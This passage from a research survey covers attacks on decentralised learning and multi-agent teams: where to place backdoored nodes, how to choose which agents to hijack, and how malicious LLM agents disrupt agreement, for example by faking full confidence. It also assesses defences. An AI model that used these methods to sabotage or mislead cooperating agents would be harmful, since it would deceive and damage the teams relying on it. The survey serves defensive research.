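| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

Position can matter this much on a ring because four compromised nodes side by side have only two honest neighbours in total, while four that are spread out have eight.

In some cases the backdoor was more successful with BALANCE than with plain averaging. This may be because the retest gave accepted neighbours a combined weight of 0.75. On a ring, a compromised neighbour has a weight of 1/3 under the averaging rule used for the score. Under BALANCE, its weight is 0.375 if the node accepts both neighbours and 0.75 if the node accepts only the compromised one.

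The retest used a looser filter than the original version of BALANCE, so it doesn't show that the original fails. Fang and colleagues reported a backdoor success rate of 1% on both networks, even for the worst-affected honest participant. In their version, a node accepted another model only if its distance from the node's own model was at most 30% of the size of the node's model, and this limit fell to 11% by the end of training. In the retest, the limit fell from 150% to 91%. A model with every parameter set to zero is at a distance of 100%, so the looser filter would have accepted such a model for about the first four fifths of training. The original backdoor attack also multiplied the harmful models by 20, which made them easier to detect. Only the change between the two columns of the table is evidence about placement.

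Fang and colleagues partly tested the effect of placement. They compared three networks, each with four malicious participants out of 20, in which 16%, 22% and 32% of all links joined a malicious participant to an honest one. Under an attack designed to defeat trimmed averaging, the highest error rate among honest participants using that rule was 39%, 55% and 87% respectively. With BALANCE it stayed at 10% or 11%. The networks themselves also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate placement, but it suggests that a strict filter can withstand more exposure to malicious participants than a loose one. Nobody seems to have tested the strict filter against malicious participants in high-scoring positions.

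A tester can calculate such positions without running any training, so has little reason to leave them out. Tests that use them may still understate the danger, because the score assumes plain averaging and a particular filter may be more vulnerable at other positions.

### What the attacker has to know

To calculate the score, an attacker needs to know the whole network, the averaging weights and the number of rounds, but not the participants' data or models. Gabrielli and Tolomei also assume that the network never changes during training. They assume the attacker knows the whole network so that no defence depends on keeping it secret, and they leave open how the attacker would learn it.

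An attacker may succeed with a much less complete map of the network. Syros and colleagues limited one attacker to a view of 20% of the nodes and made it choose its targets from those. By the end of training, its backdoor worked 98% of the time, compared with 99% for an attacker with a full map. But random placement also succeeded by then, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much the map helps. Earlier in training, the attacker with the full map did consistently better when all participants had similar data.

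A designer can make a map of the network useless to an attacker by changing which participants communicate. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each honest participant requests models from a new random set of others in every round, so no position is better than another. Because participants request models instead of accepting whatever arrives, an attacker can't send its model to everyone at once. The method only works if any two participants can communicate, so it can't be used for drones with short-range radios.

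Drawing new neighbours each round also creates a risk that fixed neighbours don't. With five compromised participants out of 50, an honest node that requests five models has about a 0.5% chance of getting mostly harmful ones. Across 45 honest nodes and 30 rounds, this would happen about seven times. The filter therefore has to cope with an occasional bad draw, even though the attacker cannot choose which node it affects.

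## Choosing which agents to attack in multi-agent reinforcement learning

In decentralised training, an attacker can work out which agents to attack from the communication network alone. But teams trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning often have no fixed network, and how much an agent matters depends on what it is doing. In a simulated battle, for example, a hijacked soldier at the front may do more harm than one at the back, so the best target can change as the front moves.

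The simplest attacks add random noise to what agents see or do. A more deliberate attacker gives some agents a policy trained to lower the team's reward, and the most deliberate attacker also chooses which agents get it. In most studies, the team has stopped learning before the attack begins.

### Random noise and aimed perturbations

In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) attacked teams of three agents that chase one prey. At every step, they picked one, two or all three agents at random and slightly changed their observations, actions or both. In one version, the changes were random. In the other, the attacker used the team's own neural networks to look for changes that would lower the team's expected reward. Both versions used the same limits on the size of the changes and picked agents in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing the changes deliberately.

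The best-performing three-agent team lost these shares of its normal reward:

| What the attacker changes | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, at random | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Observations, aimed | 2.7% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Actions, at random | 0.9% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Actions, aimed | 2.1% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Both, at random | 3.7% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Both, aimed | 5.2% | 7.7% | 9.9% |

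Each figure is an average over 2,500 episodes, but rewards vary so much between episodes that a gap of less than about three percentage points could be due to chance. Aiming the perturbations clearly helped when the attacker changed the actions of two or three agents. When the attacker changed both observations and actions, the advantage over random noise was too small to be sure of.

Deliberate changes to observations did less damage than random noise. An ideal attacker could always do at least as much damage as noise of the same size, because it could copy the noise, so this result suggests that the attack's search method was weak. Guo and colleagues also measured how far each attack shifted the agents' actions, and the deliberate changes to observations shifted them less than noise did.

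Noise can also be structured to do more harm. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker that can't see the agents' observations or actions. It shifts each agent's observations in a direction perpendicular to all the others, so that teammates disagree about their surroundings. In foraging and warehouse games, this consistently did more damage than the most damaging of five kinds of random noise, but in several battles from the video game StarCraft II, it did hardly more damage than noise.

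### One compromised agent

Once a team has stopped learning, each agent's teammates behave like part of its environment. Training a harmful policy for one agent is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the team's reward reversed.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, compare several attacks in StarCraft battles, where each soldier is an agent and the team fights units controlled by the game. With an attack at every step, the teams won this share of their battles:

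| Attack | 8 agents | 27 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% |
| Random noise in every agent's observations | 6% | 23% |
| One default agent, misled through its observations | 32% | 47% |
| One default agent, under direct control | 25% | 39% |
| One agent, chosen afresh at every step and misled through its observations | 0% | 28% |

A single agent can do a lot of harm even if the attacker doesn't choose which one. An attacker who directly controlled one default agent out of 27 cut the win rate from 94% to 39%.

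The attacker that chose a new victim at every step did even more damage, although it could only mislead its victim, not control it. Its advantage must come from choosing and changing victims, or from having learned more harmful actions. The comparison can't separate these effects because each attack also used a different method to decide what the victim should do.

Noise did the most damage to the larger team, but it affected all 27 agents and was about twice as strong as the perturbation of the single chosen agent. It was also much easier to detect. A standard detector scored 0.91 against the noise and 0.36 against the attacker that kept changing its victim, where a score of 1 means finding every attack with no false alarms.

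### Finding the most damaging group

With hundreds of agents, an attacker cannot test every possible group. There are about 4 × 10²² ways to choose 18 agents out of 144, for example. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's task as a problem with two levels. At the upper level, the attacker chooses k agents, which stay the same for the whole episode. At the lower level, it trains the most harmful policy for those agents. The levels depend on each other because the attacker learns how much harm a group can do only by training a policy for it.

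The upper level is hard even if the attacker knows exactly what each agent contributes. Suppose three drones relay signals for six ground stations, and a station goes offline if any drone that serves it is compromised. Drone A serves stations 2, 3, 4 and 5, drone B serves 1, 2 and 3, and drone C serves 4, 5 and 6. Drone A is the best single target, but the best pair is B and C, which takes all six stations offline, while any pair that includes A takes only five offline.

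This is an example of the maximum coverage problem, which asks for the k sets that together contain the most items. The problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves it in every case. Li and colleagues show that any maximum coverage problem can be rewritten as a choice of agents to attack, so choosing the agents is at least as hard.

### Estimating the damage without training an attack

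To avoid training a harmful policy for every group, Li and colleagues estimate the damage from recordings of the team's normal play. They learn a value function, which predicts each agent's future reward from its situation. At every step of the prediction, they subtract a penalty:

(c + γ + cγ) × ‖Q‖

Here c is 1 if the agent is compromised and 0 if it isn't, γ is the fraction of the team that is compromised, and ‖Q‖ is the overall size of the rewards the agent expects from its possible actions in normal play. If 18 of 144 agents are compromised, γ is 0.125, and the penalty is 1.25‖Q‖ for a compromised agent and 0.125‖Q‖ for any other.

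The estimated damage from attacking a group is the fall in predicted reward, averaged over the team. One version of the method builds the group greedily, always adding the agent that raises the estimate most. Another uses reinforcement learning to choose the sequence of agents. The attacker trains a harmful policy for the group only once, after choosing it.

The estimates agreed closely with the results of attacks that Li and colleagues trained. The correlation was 0.97 in Battle, a game between two large armies, and 0.91 in Taxi, where the agents serve ride requests.

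However, the estimate leaves out the difficulty of the original problem, because each agent's predicted reward depends on whether it is compromised and on how many others are, but not on which others. For a given k, the group with the highest estimate is therefore the k agents with the largest individual losses, which a computer can find by sorting a list. In the relay example, this ranking would put drone A first and miss the best pair. Li and colleagues argue that their simplification keeps the best solution to the original problem, but this can't be true when agents' contributions overlap in this way. The simplification is more reasonable in a large crowd, where any two agents may interact very little.

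### What choosing the group adds

The attacked agents in this study's random baseline also follow a trained harmful policy, so the difference between the columns below comes only from the choice of agents. The table gives the team's reward in Battle, with the standard deviation over five runs. Lower rewards mean more damage.

| Agents attacked | Random | Most connections | Greedy choice | Learned choice |
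|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 64 | 298 ± 77 | 305 ± 45 | 288 ± 9 | 282 ± 17 |
| 16 of 64 | 97 ± 35 | 94 ± 35 | 72 ± 20 | 78 ± 2 |
| 18 of 144 | 731 ± 117 | 693 ± 99 | 611 ± 31 | 505 ± 31 |
| 36 of 144 | 250 ± 120 | 141 ± 77 | 86 ± 35 | 86 ± 39 |
| 72 of 144 | −1,809 ± 131 | −2,015 ± 671 | −2,580 ± 256 | −2,838 ± 483 |

With 8 of 64 agents under attack, the learned choice of agents had no clear advantage over a random one, because the gap in reward was well within the spread of the random runs. With 18 of 144 under attack, the team earned 31% less reward under the learned choice than under a random one. That was a drop of 226, while doubling the number of randomly chosen agents from 18 to 36 lowered the reward by 481. If reward falls evenly between 18 and 36 agents, the learned choice lowered it as much as attacking eight or nine more randomly chosen agents would have.

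Picking the agents with the most connections usually worked little better than picking at random. In this study, two agents are connected if they can see each other, so the method favours agents in the middle of the group. The value function instead assigns the largest losses to agents on the side facing the enemy, which fight more often and earn more of the reward. In Taxi, the most vulnerable agents are near the centre of the map, where most ride requests appear.

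The method also beat random choice in most Taxi tests. With 36 of 100 taxis under attack, the score was 884 with random targets and 652 with learned ones. The exception was the test with 16 taxis under attack, where choosing the best-connected taxis did more damage than either version of the method. The Taxi scores rise as more taxis are attacked, which is odd for a measure of team reward, so only scores for the same number of targets are safe to compare.

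Li and colleagues also map how one compromised agent affects its teammates, and conclude that in Battle it mainly harms agents in the same row. The formula for these maps doesn't depend on which agent is compromised, so the maps can show which agents would suffer most from having some compromised teammate, but not how the harm spreads from a particular one.

### A selection rule that needs only observations

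An attacker may be able to choose which agents to attack well without knowing the rewards. Andam and colleagues also study an attacker that can read the agents' observations but not their actions, rewards or policies. It trains a neural network to predict each agent's observations from those of its teammates, then changes the observations so that these predictions fail. In two StarCraft tasks, this attack did nearly as much damage as one with full access to the team's policies.

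If the attacker can attack only some of the agents, it picks those whose observations are easiest to predict. These agents probably hold information that many teammates share, so misleading them should cause the most disagreement.

Andam and colleagues tested this rule separately by combining it with the perpendicular shifts described earlier, which don't depend on the observations. On average, choosing targets by the rule rather than at random reduced the team's return by a further 11.5% of its normal level in foraging games, 6.2% in warehouse games and 6.3% in StarCraft.

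The benefit of choosing targets with the rule varied greatly between tasks. In one foraging game, three agents can collect food only if all of them act together. Attacking two agents chosen with the rule reduced the team's return by up to an extra 58% of its normal level, compared with attacking two chosen at random, but when only one agent was attacked, the extra loss was never more than 4%. In some warehouse and StarCraft tests, attacking random agents did slightly more damage. Each result comes from only 50 episodes, so small differences mean little.

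Because the perturbation had the same strength and pattern in both cases, the comparison is good evidence that the choice of targets matters. But the rule for choosing targets depends on the agents' current observations, so the targets can change during an episode. Some of the gain may therefore come from switching targets, which also helps a weak attacker in the coordination game.

Lost reward can understate the harm from these attacks. In one foraging game where the attacker misled all the agents, the strongest perturbations made episodes nearly four times as long. A real team slowed this much would use far more energy and time, even if it eventually finished the job.

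### Striking the agents that come to help

Teammates often change their plans to help an agent in trouble. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that exploits this:

1. It picks one agent at random and makes it take the action that most lowers the team's expected reward.
2. It estimates which teammates would change their behaviour most to make up for the loss.
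3. For the next three steps, it makes those teammates take harmful actions.

The attacker can do this only once or twice in a battle, and it tends to choose moments when the predicted damage from the whole sequence is highest.

Across six StarCraft scenarios, undefended teams won an average of 99% of battles when not attacked and 79% when random agents took random actions at random times. They won 70% against attacks that force one agent at a time to take harmful actions, and 39% against the Wolfpack attack. These attacks differ in how many agents they target, when they occur and what they make agents do, so the averages don't isolate the effect of choosing helpers as targets.

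Lee and colleagues tested the choice of agents separately in two of the scenarios. The attacker did less damage when it struck the agents nearest to the first victim instead of the likely helpers. It also did less damage when it made the same number of attacks but picked both the follow-up targets and the timing at random.

Coordinated attacks need a team large enough to have helpers. In a battle with eight identical soldiers, the win rate was 11% under the Wolfpack attack and 71% under single-agent attacks. In one of the battles with only three agents, the Wolfpack attack was weaker, with a win rate of 84% compared with 72% under single-agent attacks.

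### Training teams against attacks

A common defence is adversarial training, in which the team keeps learning while an attacker interferes. Lee and colleagues trained teams against different attackers and then tested each team against all of them. The average win rates over the six scenarios were:

| Attacks during training | No attack | Random attack | Single-agent attack | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
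| None | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| An attacker fitted to the current team (RARL) | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Varied single-agent attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Training against random attacks did not reduce normal performance and helped against every attack, but it recovered less than half of the performance lost to the Wolfpack attack. ROMANCE gave much better protection than random training against single-agent attacks, but no better protection against the Wolfpack attack, and it slightly lowered the normal win rate. Training against an attacker fitted to the current team lowered the normal win rate most, mainly because some runs failed badly.

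Teams trained against the Wolfpack attack did best in every column, including against random attacks. They learned to cover for several missing helpers at once, which also prepares them for losing one agent or a few random ones. The result against the Wolfpack attack itself overstates their robustness because they trained against the same kind of attack, although the test attackers came from separate training runs.

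Some randomness in the training attacks made the teams more robust. Choosing the first victim deliberately could make the attack slightly stronger, but teams that trained against this version were less robust because they saw less varied attacks. Always attacking at the worst moments had the same drawback, while spreading the attacks evenly over time made them too mild. An attack that is too strong can also stop a team from learning. In the eight-soldier battle, training worked best with three follow-up victims and got worse with four.

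Other tests of adversarial training are less encouraging. ROMANCE changes agents' actions during training, but Chen and colleagues tested it by tampering with agents' observations. In the eight-agent battle, ROMANCE raised the win rate from 6% to 10% against noise in every agent's observations, and from 32% to 37% against an attacker that misled one default agent. Against the attacker that chose a new victim at every step, teams trained with and without ROMANCE lost every battle. With no attack, ROMANCE lowered the win rate from 100% to 94%. It caused no such drop in Lee and colleagues' version of the same battle, so the drop seems to depend on the details of training.

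Guo and colleagues found that defences can protect a team from random changes without protecting it from deliberate ones. They tested three defended teams in the predator-prey game by changing the observations and actions of all three agents. The comparable undefended team lost 4.8% of its reward to random changes and 5.4% to deliberate ones. The defended teams lost between 1.9% and 4.8% to random changes, but between 6.6% and 7.0% to deliberate ones.

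The increase from 5.4% to about 7% could be chance, but there is no sign that the defences helped against aimed changes. Each defence covered only observations or only actions, while the attacker changed both. Guo and colleagues suggest another reason, that a better-trained team gives more accurate guidance to an attacker that uses the team's own networks. These tests can't show how much the defences reduce normal performance, because Guo and colleagues kept only defended teams that did about as well as undefended ones.

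### When training partners sabotage the task

Another form of adversarial training gives an agent difficult partners so that it learns to work with many kinds of teammate. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out that in cooperative games, a partner rewarded for exposing the agent's weaknesses can succeed just by blocking the task. If two agents have to carry a box together, for example, the partner can refuse to lift its end. The other agent then gets no reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

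Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow a partner to follow only policies that would be best with some possible teammate. The partner can carry the box by an unexpected route, because that would be best with a teammate who took the same route, but it can't refuse to carry the box. The method performed well in several cooperative games and in others where the players' interests only partly coincide.

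Training only with rational partners suits a team that will meet unfamiliar but well-meaning partners. A hijacked agent need not act rationally, however, and the team would never have practised working around a partner that refuses to help, so it would need some other defence against sabotage.

### Working out which teammate is compromised

A team that prepares for any teammate to be compromised may become too cautious with the ones that aren't. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead have each agent estimate which teammates are compromised and choose its actions accordingly. At the start of an episode, every agent is randomly assigned a hidden type, either cooperative or Byzantine (compromised), and each agent updates its beliefs about its teammates' types as it watches them. A neural network learns during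 training to form these beliefs from an agent's past observations and actions, because the agent won't know its teammates' policies when the team is in use.

Beliefs matter because the same behaviour can call for opposite responses. In one StarCraft battle, a compromised agent on a team without beliefs advanced. Two wounded teammates apparently took this as help and retreated, leaving a third, badly wounded teammate to face the enemy alone. A team with beliefs learned to pull back its wounded members while a healthy one shielded them, and to concentrate its fire despite the compromised agent.

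Li, Guo and colleagues tested the method in a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a four-agent StarCraft battle. They trained a harmful policy for each agent in turn, so the results don't depend on a single choice of victim. In all three games, the defended team did about as well as one that knew from the start which agent was compromised. With no attack, it did about as well as an undefended team.

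The same teams faced agents that acted at random, agents with noisy observations, and harmful policies trained against other teams. Averaged over all these disturbances, their reward was about 6% higher than the other methods' in the two simpler games and 25% higher in StarCraft. They coped with noisy observations without training on them. Li, Guo and colleagues explain that noise in an agent's observations affects its teammates only through the agent's actions, which the teams had learned to handle.

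They also prove that, given enough time, an agent that uses its beliefs does at least as well against the worst attacker as one that only averages over who might be compromised. The proof relies on the beliefs eventually becoming correct. In a short battle, a compromised agent may do damage before its teammates recognise it.

The method assumes that a single attacker controls the same agent for a whole episode. An attacker that changes its victim at every step, like the one Chen and colleagues built, would repeatedly make the team's beliefs outdated. Evidence about the previous victim could lead the team to distrust an agent that is no longer compromised.

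Identifying the compromised agents would make the rest of the defence simpler. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who can overwrite the actions of a given compromised group at every step, with no overall limit. The paper proves that the best policy against that group needs only the current state and the step number, so remembering earlier behaviour adds nothing. The proof doesn't cover an attacker with a limited number of strikes, such as the one in the Wolfpack study. Against that attacker, a team may also need to track how many strikes are left.

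## Agreement experiments with people and with language models

The theory of consensus assumes that every honest agent follows a known rule, such as trimmed averaging. People and language models don't follow such rules reliably, so researchers need experiments to measure how often groups of people or models agree and how much a few saboteurs can disrupt them.

### Sixty seconds to agree on a colour

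Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*, recruited 556 people online to play 1,080 games. In each game, 20 players had 60 seconds to agree on red or green. They saw only the colours of their neighbours in a network and could change their own colour at any time. Each player earned 15 cents a game, plus 20 cents if all 20 ended on the same colour.

Some games also had two or five adversaries, who each earned an extra 40 cents if the others failed to agree. Players couldn't tell who the adversaries were, and the adversaries couldn't recognise one another. In some games, players could send short messages to all their neighbours.

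Players were connected in sparse random networks (an average of 2.6 links per player), denser random networks (5.1) or networks with hubs (also 5.1). Hajaj and colleagues placed the adversaries at random and kept them in the same positions for the whole game. No games had extra players who chose colours at random, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of malice from that of noise.

Without adversaries, the players agreed in 58% of games. The rate fell with two adversaries and further with five. Part of the harm came from the adversaries' positions. In 16% of games with two adversaries and 34% of games with five, the other players were connected only through adversaries. They agreed in only 14% to 15% of those games.

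Hajaj and colleagues compare this with the result expected by chance. If two separate groups each have a 58% chance of agreeing among themselves, they will end on the same colour in about 17% of games (0.58 × 0.58 × ½). That benchmark may be too low, because small groups agree more easily. If the adversaries cut off a single player, the benchmark would be 29%. The adversaries' behaviour may therefore have done more harm than the small gap suggests, although the benchmark would be lower if the network were cut into three or more pieces.

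Messages made agreement 23.5% more likely with no adversaries, 35.1% with two, and 54.5% with five. An earlier experiment had found no such benefit, but its players could see a progress bar showing how close the whole group was to agreement. Hajaj and colleagues removed the bar, so players could learn about the group beyond their neighbours only through messages.

Messages helped most in networks with hubs. Two adversaries lowered the rate of agreement there by more than 30% without messages, but had no significant effect with them. Adversaries placed at random seldom land on a hub, so this result is little evidence about an attacker that targets one.

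### Cautious saboteurs

Most players chose their first colour to match their neighbours. Adversaries tended to choose the opposite colour, but in games without trusted players nearby, their neighbours' colours influenced them only about a seventh as strongly as they influenced other players.

A longer version of the paper, *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (Hajaj, Yu and colleagues, 2018), also analyses the messages. An ordinary player sent about 21 per game and an adversary four. Adversaries were more likely than others to recommend a colour that most of their neighbours weren't using, but only when the majority was narrow. When they reported their neighbours' colours, they made larger errors than ordinary players (0.5 against 0.3 on a scale adjusted for the number of neighbours). Trusted players had no reason to lie, yet their error was 0.4, so much of the inaccuracy was probably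 carelessness.

Hajaj and colleagues suggest that the adversaries held back to avoid detection. They may also have found the task difficult or disliked spoiling the game. In any of these cases, a practised saboteur could probably do more damage than they did.

In some games, the experimenters marked one, two or five of the 20 players as trusted, and those players' neighbours could see the mark. This made almost no difference overall, and helped only when there were five adversaries and players could send messages. Trusted players have good intentions but no better information than anyone else, so adversaries can mislead them too. Hajaj, Joveski and colleagues (2021) report the same pattern in *Robust coordination in adversarial social networks*.

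To study what happens when an attacker chooses the adversaries' positions, Hajaj and colleagues fitted simulated players to the data from games without messages. The simulated rates of agreement were within 14 percentage points of the real ones. The simulated attacker placed adversaries at the positions that together had the most distinct neighbours. Even two adversaries placed this way made agreement rare on all three kinds of network, and far rarer than two placed at random. The adversaries followed the same fitted rules in both cases, so the difference comes from their positions.

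Choosing good positions for the trusted players before the attacker moved helped only a little. It helped much more against adversaries placed at random, especially in networks with hubs. Because the simulated players couldn't send messages, these results don't show whether messages would protect a network whose hubs are under attack.

### Language models that only had to pick a number

Agreement should be easier when the participants have no preference about the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each language-model agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on one of these numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

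With no adversaries, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. These are small open models from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform.

Warning the agents about adversaries reduced agreement even though no malicious agents were present in any of the runs compared. Qwen3-14B agents reached agreement in 59.1% of runs when the instructions said that malicious agents might be present, compared with 75.4% when the instructions said that everyone was honest.

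Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the rate of agreement. The honest agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong value.

The voting rule may account for some of these failures. Malicious agents could also vote, and their instructions recommended voting to continue. With three or four malicious agents in the group, the two-thirds rule required all eight honest agents to vote to stop in the same round. A group could therefore agree on a number and still fail because one honest agent wasn't sure that the group had agreed.

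In games without adversaries, a fixed rule would have solved the problem. If every agent adopted the smallest starting number, they would all agree after one exchange. The agents' instructions were instead to look for the most common proposal, but more than half of games with eight agents start with eight different numbers, so no proposal is the most common at first. The classical results guarantee only that a suitable rule exists, so agents who want to agree may still fail to find one.

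### Adding a filter

Anand and Pappas tested whether a trimming filter could make up for the lack of a rule. Their 15 honest agents all ran the small model Llama-3.2-3B and again had to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Each agent saw only the proposals from the previous round. There was no vote, and a run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end.

The filter removed the highest and lowest proposals before the model saw the list. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed over ten trials. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

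| Temperature | No adversaries, no filter | 2 adversaries, no filter | 2 adversaries, filter | 4 adversaries, no filter | 4 adversaries, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten trials give only rough estimates. In other tests at temperature 0.5 with two adversaries and no filter, the rate ranged from 20% to 70%, and giving the agents more rounds had no consistent effect. But the jump from 0% to 100% at temperature 0.7 is much too large to be chance.

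However, this attack was easy to filter out. The adversaries had instructions to push towards the top or bottom of the range, which are exactly the values the filter removes, and they didn't know about the filter. The filter kept working even when there were more adversaries than the classical limit allows, which shows that the attack was far from the worst case. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest agents' range.

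Some of the filter's benefit was unrelated to adversaries, since a filter set for six of them raised agreement from 60% to 100% when none were present. Such a filter leaves each honest agent with only the two or three values in the middle of the list, so all the agents see nearly the same numbers and have less to disagree about.

The filter added little on a sparser network, where the agents already agreed in most runs. That network met the classical condition for up to four adversaries.

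### When the answers are not numbers

A filter can sort heights or whole numbers directly, but it can sort solutions to a mathematics problem only once each has a score. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use each agent's confidence in its own answer as the score. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their confidence, and in another, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity.

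Stated confidence is easy to fake. Lee and colleagues tested this measure against an adversary that always claimed complete confidence, and compared it with their own method. In that method, the receiving agent scores every answer, discards up to F of those that score below its own, and rewrites its answer using the rest.

The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds of discussion in which all seven agents could communicate directly. The first three tests used four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary. The last used four copies of GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries.

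| Problems | Senders state their confidence | Receivers score the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT-25) | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Using stronger models didn't solve the problem of faked confidence. GPT-5.6-sol initially got every answer right but still switched to wrong ones, because the rule gave more weight to an adversary's claimed confidence than to the content of its answer.

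Lee and colleagues also require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, so that discarding F answers can't cut the agents off from one another. Their results were similar on complete networks, random networks and a sparse design, but all of these met the condition, so the experiments don't show how much worse the method would do on a network that failed it.

The method discards only answers with low scores, so a wrong answer that convinces the receiver always gets through. The filter for numbers doesn't have this weakness because it trims both ends of the list. The adversaries in the tests didn't try to exploit it and only repeated stored answers from a weaker model.

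Another test, by Lee and colleagues, comes close to isolating the effect of how unreliable agents behave. It kept four strong agents and three unreliable ones, and varied how many of the three were adversaries rather than weak but honest models. Averaged over the three kinds of network, most honest agents reached the right answer on 90% of problems with one adversary, 86% with two and 88% with three. With only 30 problems, those differences could be due to chance. Receiver scoring worked about equally well against both kinds of agent, perhaps because the adversaries' answers were no more persuasive than a weak model's.

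### Agents that fail at random

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies random errors instead of attacks. Agents answer a question, twice read their neighbours' answers and revise their own, and then take a majority vote. In every round, each agent has probability p of giving a random answer, so the affected agents can change from round to round.

The resilience score is the group's average accuracy as p goes from 0 to 1, divided by its accuracy at p = 0. Without lucky guesses, a lone agent would score 0.5, because its accuracy would fall in a straight line to zero. The score measures only the share of a group's ability that survives. For example, one network that Zhou and colleagues describe has a resilience of 0.81 but answers only 41% of questions correctly.

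ResMAS trains a language model to design networks with a given number of agents and links, then rewrites each agent's instructions to suit its neighbours. On difficult mathematics problems with 10 to 20 agents, it had an average resilience of 0.84. Two methods that used random networks and improved only the instructions scored 0.79 and 0.80. A method that improved only the network scored 0.54. Good instructions seem to have mattered more than the choice of network, although removing either part of ResMAS lowered its score.

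More agents and more links generally raised resilience. For a fixed number of links, ResMAS tended to spread them evenly. In one example, it gave each of ten agents the same number of links, while a competing method attached many agents to a single hub.

### One honest agent in a star

Zheng and colleagues vary the position of the unreliable agents. They list random, central and outlying placements for several networks, but report separate results only for the star, in which one central agent is linked to all the others. Six of the seven agents used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and the honest agent used GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues call the six "malicious", although they were trying to answer correctly.

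Six of the seven agents are malicious, so the comparison tests where to put the only honest one. The table gives the share of all seven agents with an acceptable answer before and after discussion, not weighted by confidence. The safety questions, such as how to choke an opponent in judo, sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Position of the honest agent | Mathematics | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
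| Centre | 64% → 87% | 34% → 94% |
| Edge | 71% → 74% | 23% → 34% |

If positions were assigned at random, the honest agent would be at the edge six times out of seven. Averaging the results in that proportion gives a final accuracy of 76% in mathematics and 43% on the safety questions. An attacker who always took the centre would lower these to 74% and 34%. It would gain little because it controls so many agents that one of them would nearly always get the centre by chance. With only one malicious agent, chance would give it the centre one time in seven, so choosing the position should matter much more.

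Each result comes from only ten questions, chosen because the strong model tended to do well on them and the weak one badly. But the version that measures confidence from internal activity clearly shows why position matters. When the honest agent was at the edge, only the central agent copied its answer, so final accuracy was always 2/7. Accuracy was 100% when the honest agent was at the centre, because all six others copied it at once.

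With more rounds, a weak but honest central agent could have passed the right answer on to everyone. A real saboteur in the centre would have refused to pass it on, like the adversaries who separated groups of human players. The finding that a group can tolerate six malicious agents out of seven doesn't contradict the classical limit of fewer than one third, because that limit applies to agents that lie persistently, and the six agents could learn from their neighbours.

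### Whether the same defences work against both

Neither of these studies tests the other's kind of disturbance, but their results and some simple arithmetic suggest which defences would carry over.

Spreading links evenly should help against both deliberate and random perturbations. In a connected network, ten agents that share ten one-way links evenly form a ring. Answers can travel at most two links before the vote. If all the links point the same way round, one compromised agent can therefore mislead only two others and affect three votes out of ten, whereas a compromised hub could mislead everyone.

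An attacker on the ring would still benefit from choosing which agents to compromise. Two compromised agents at least three places apart could affect six votes, a majority, while two side by side could affect only four. Two agents drawn at random would be at least three places apart with probability 5/9.

Majority voting works much better against random failures than against coordinated adversaries. If six agents out of ten answer with random numbers, their votes scatter and the other four usually win, but six adversaries who agreed on one wrong number would outvote them.

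Extra links also help less reliably when someone is lying. In Hajaj and colleagues' simulations, denser networks made agreement more likely with or without adversaries. But Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, found that with five agents, accuracy stopped improving at six links and dropped beyond seven. They think longer discussions overloaded the models.

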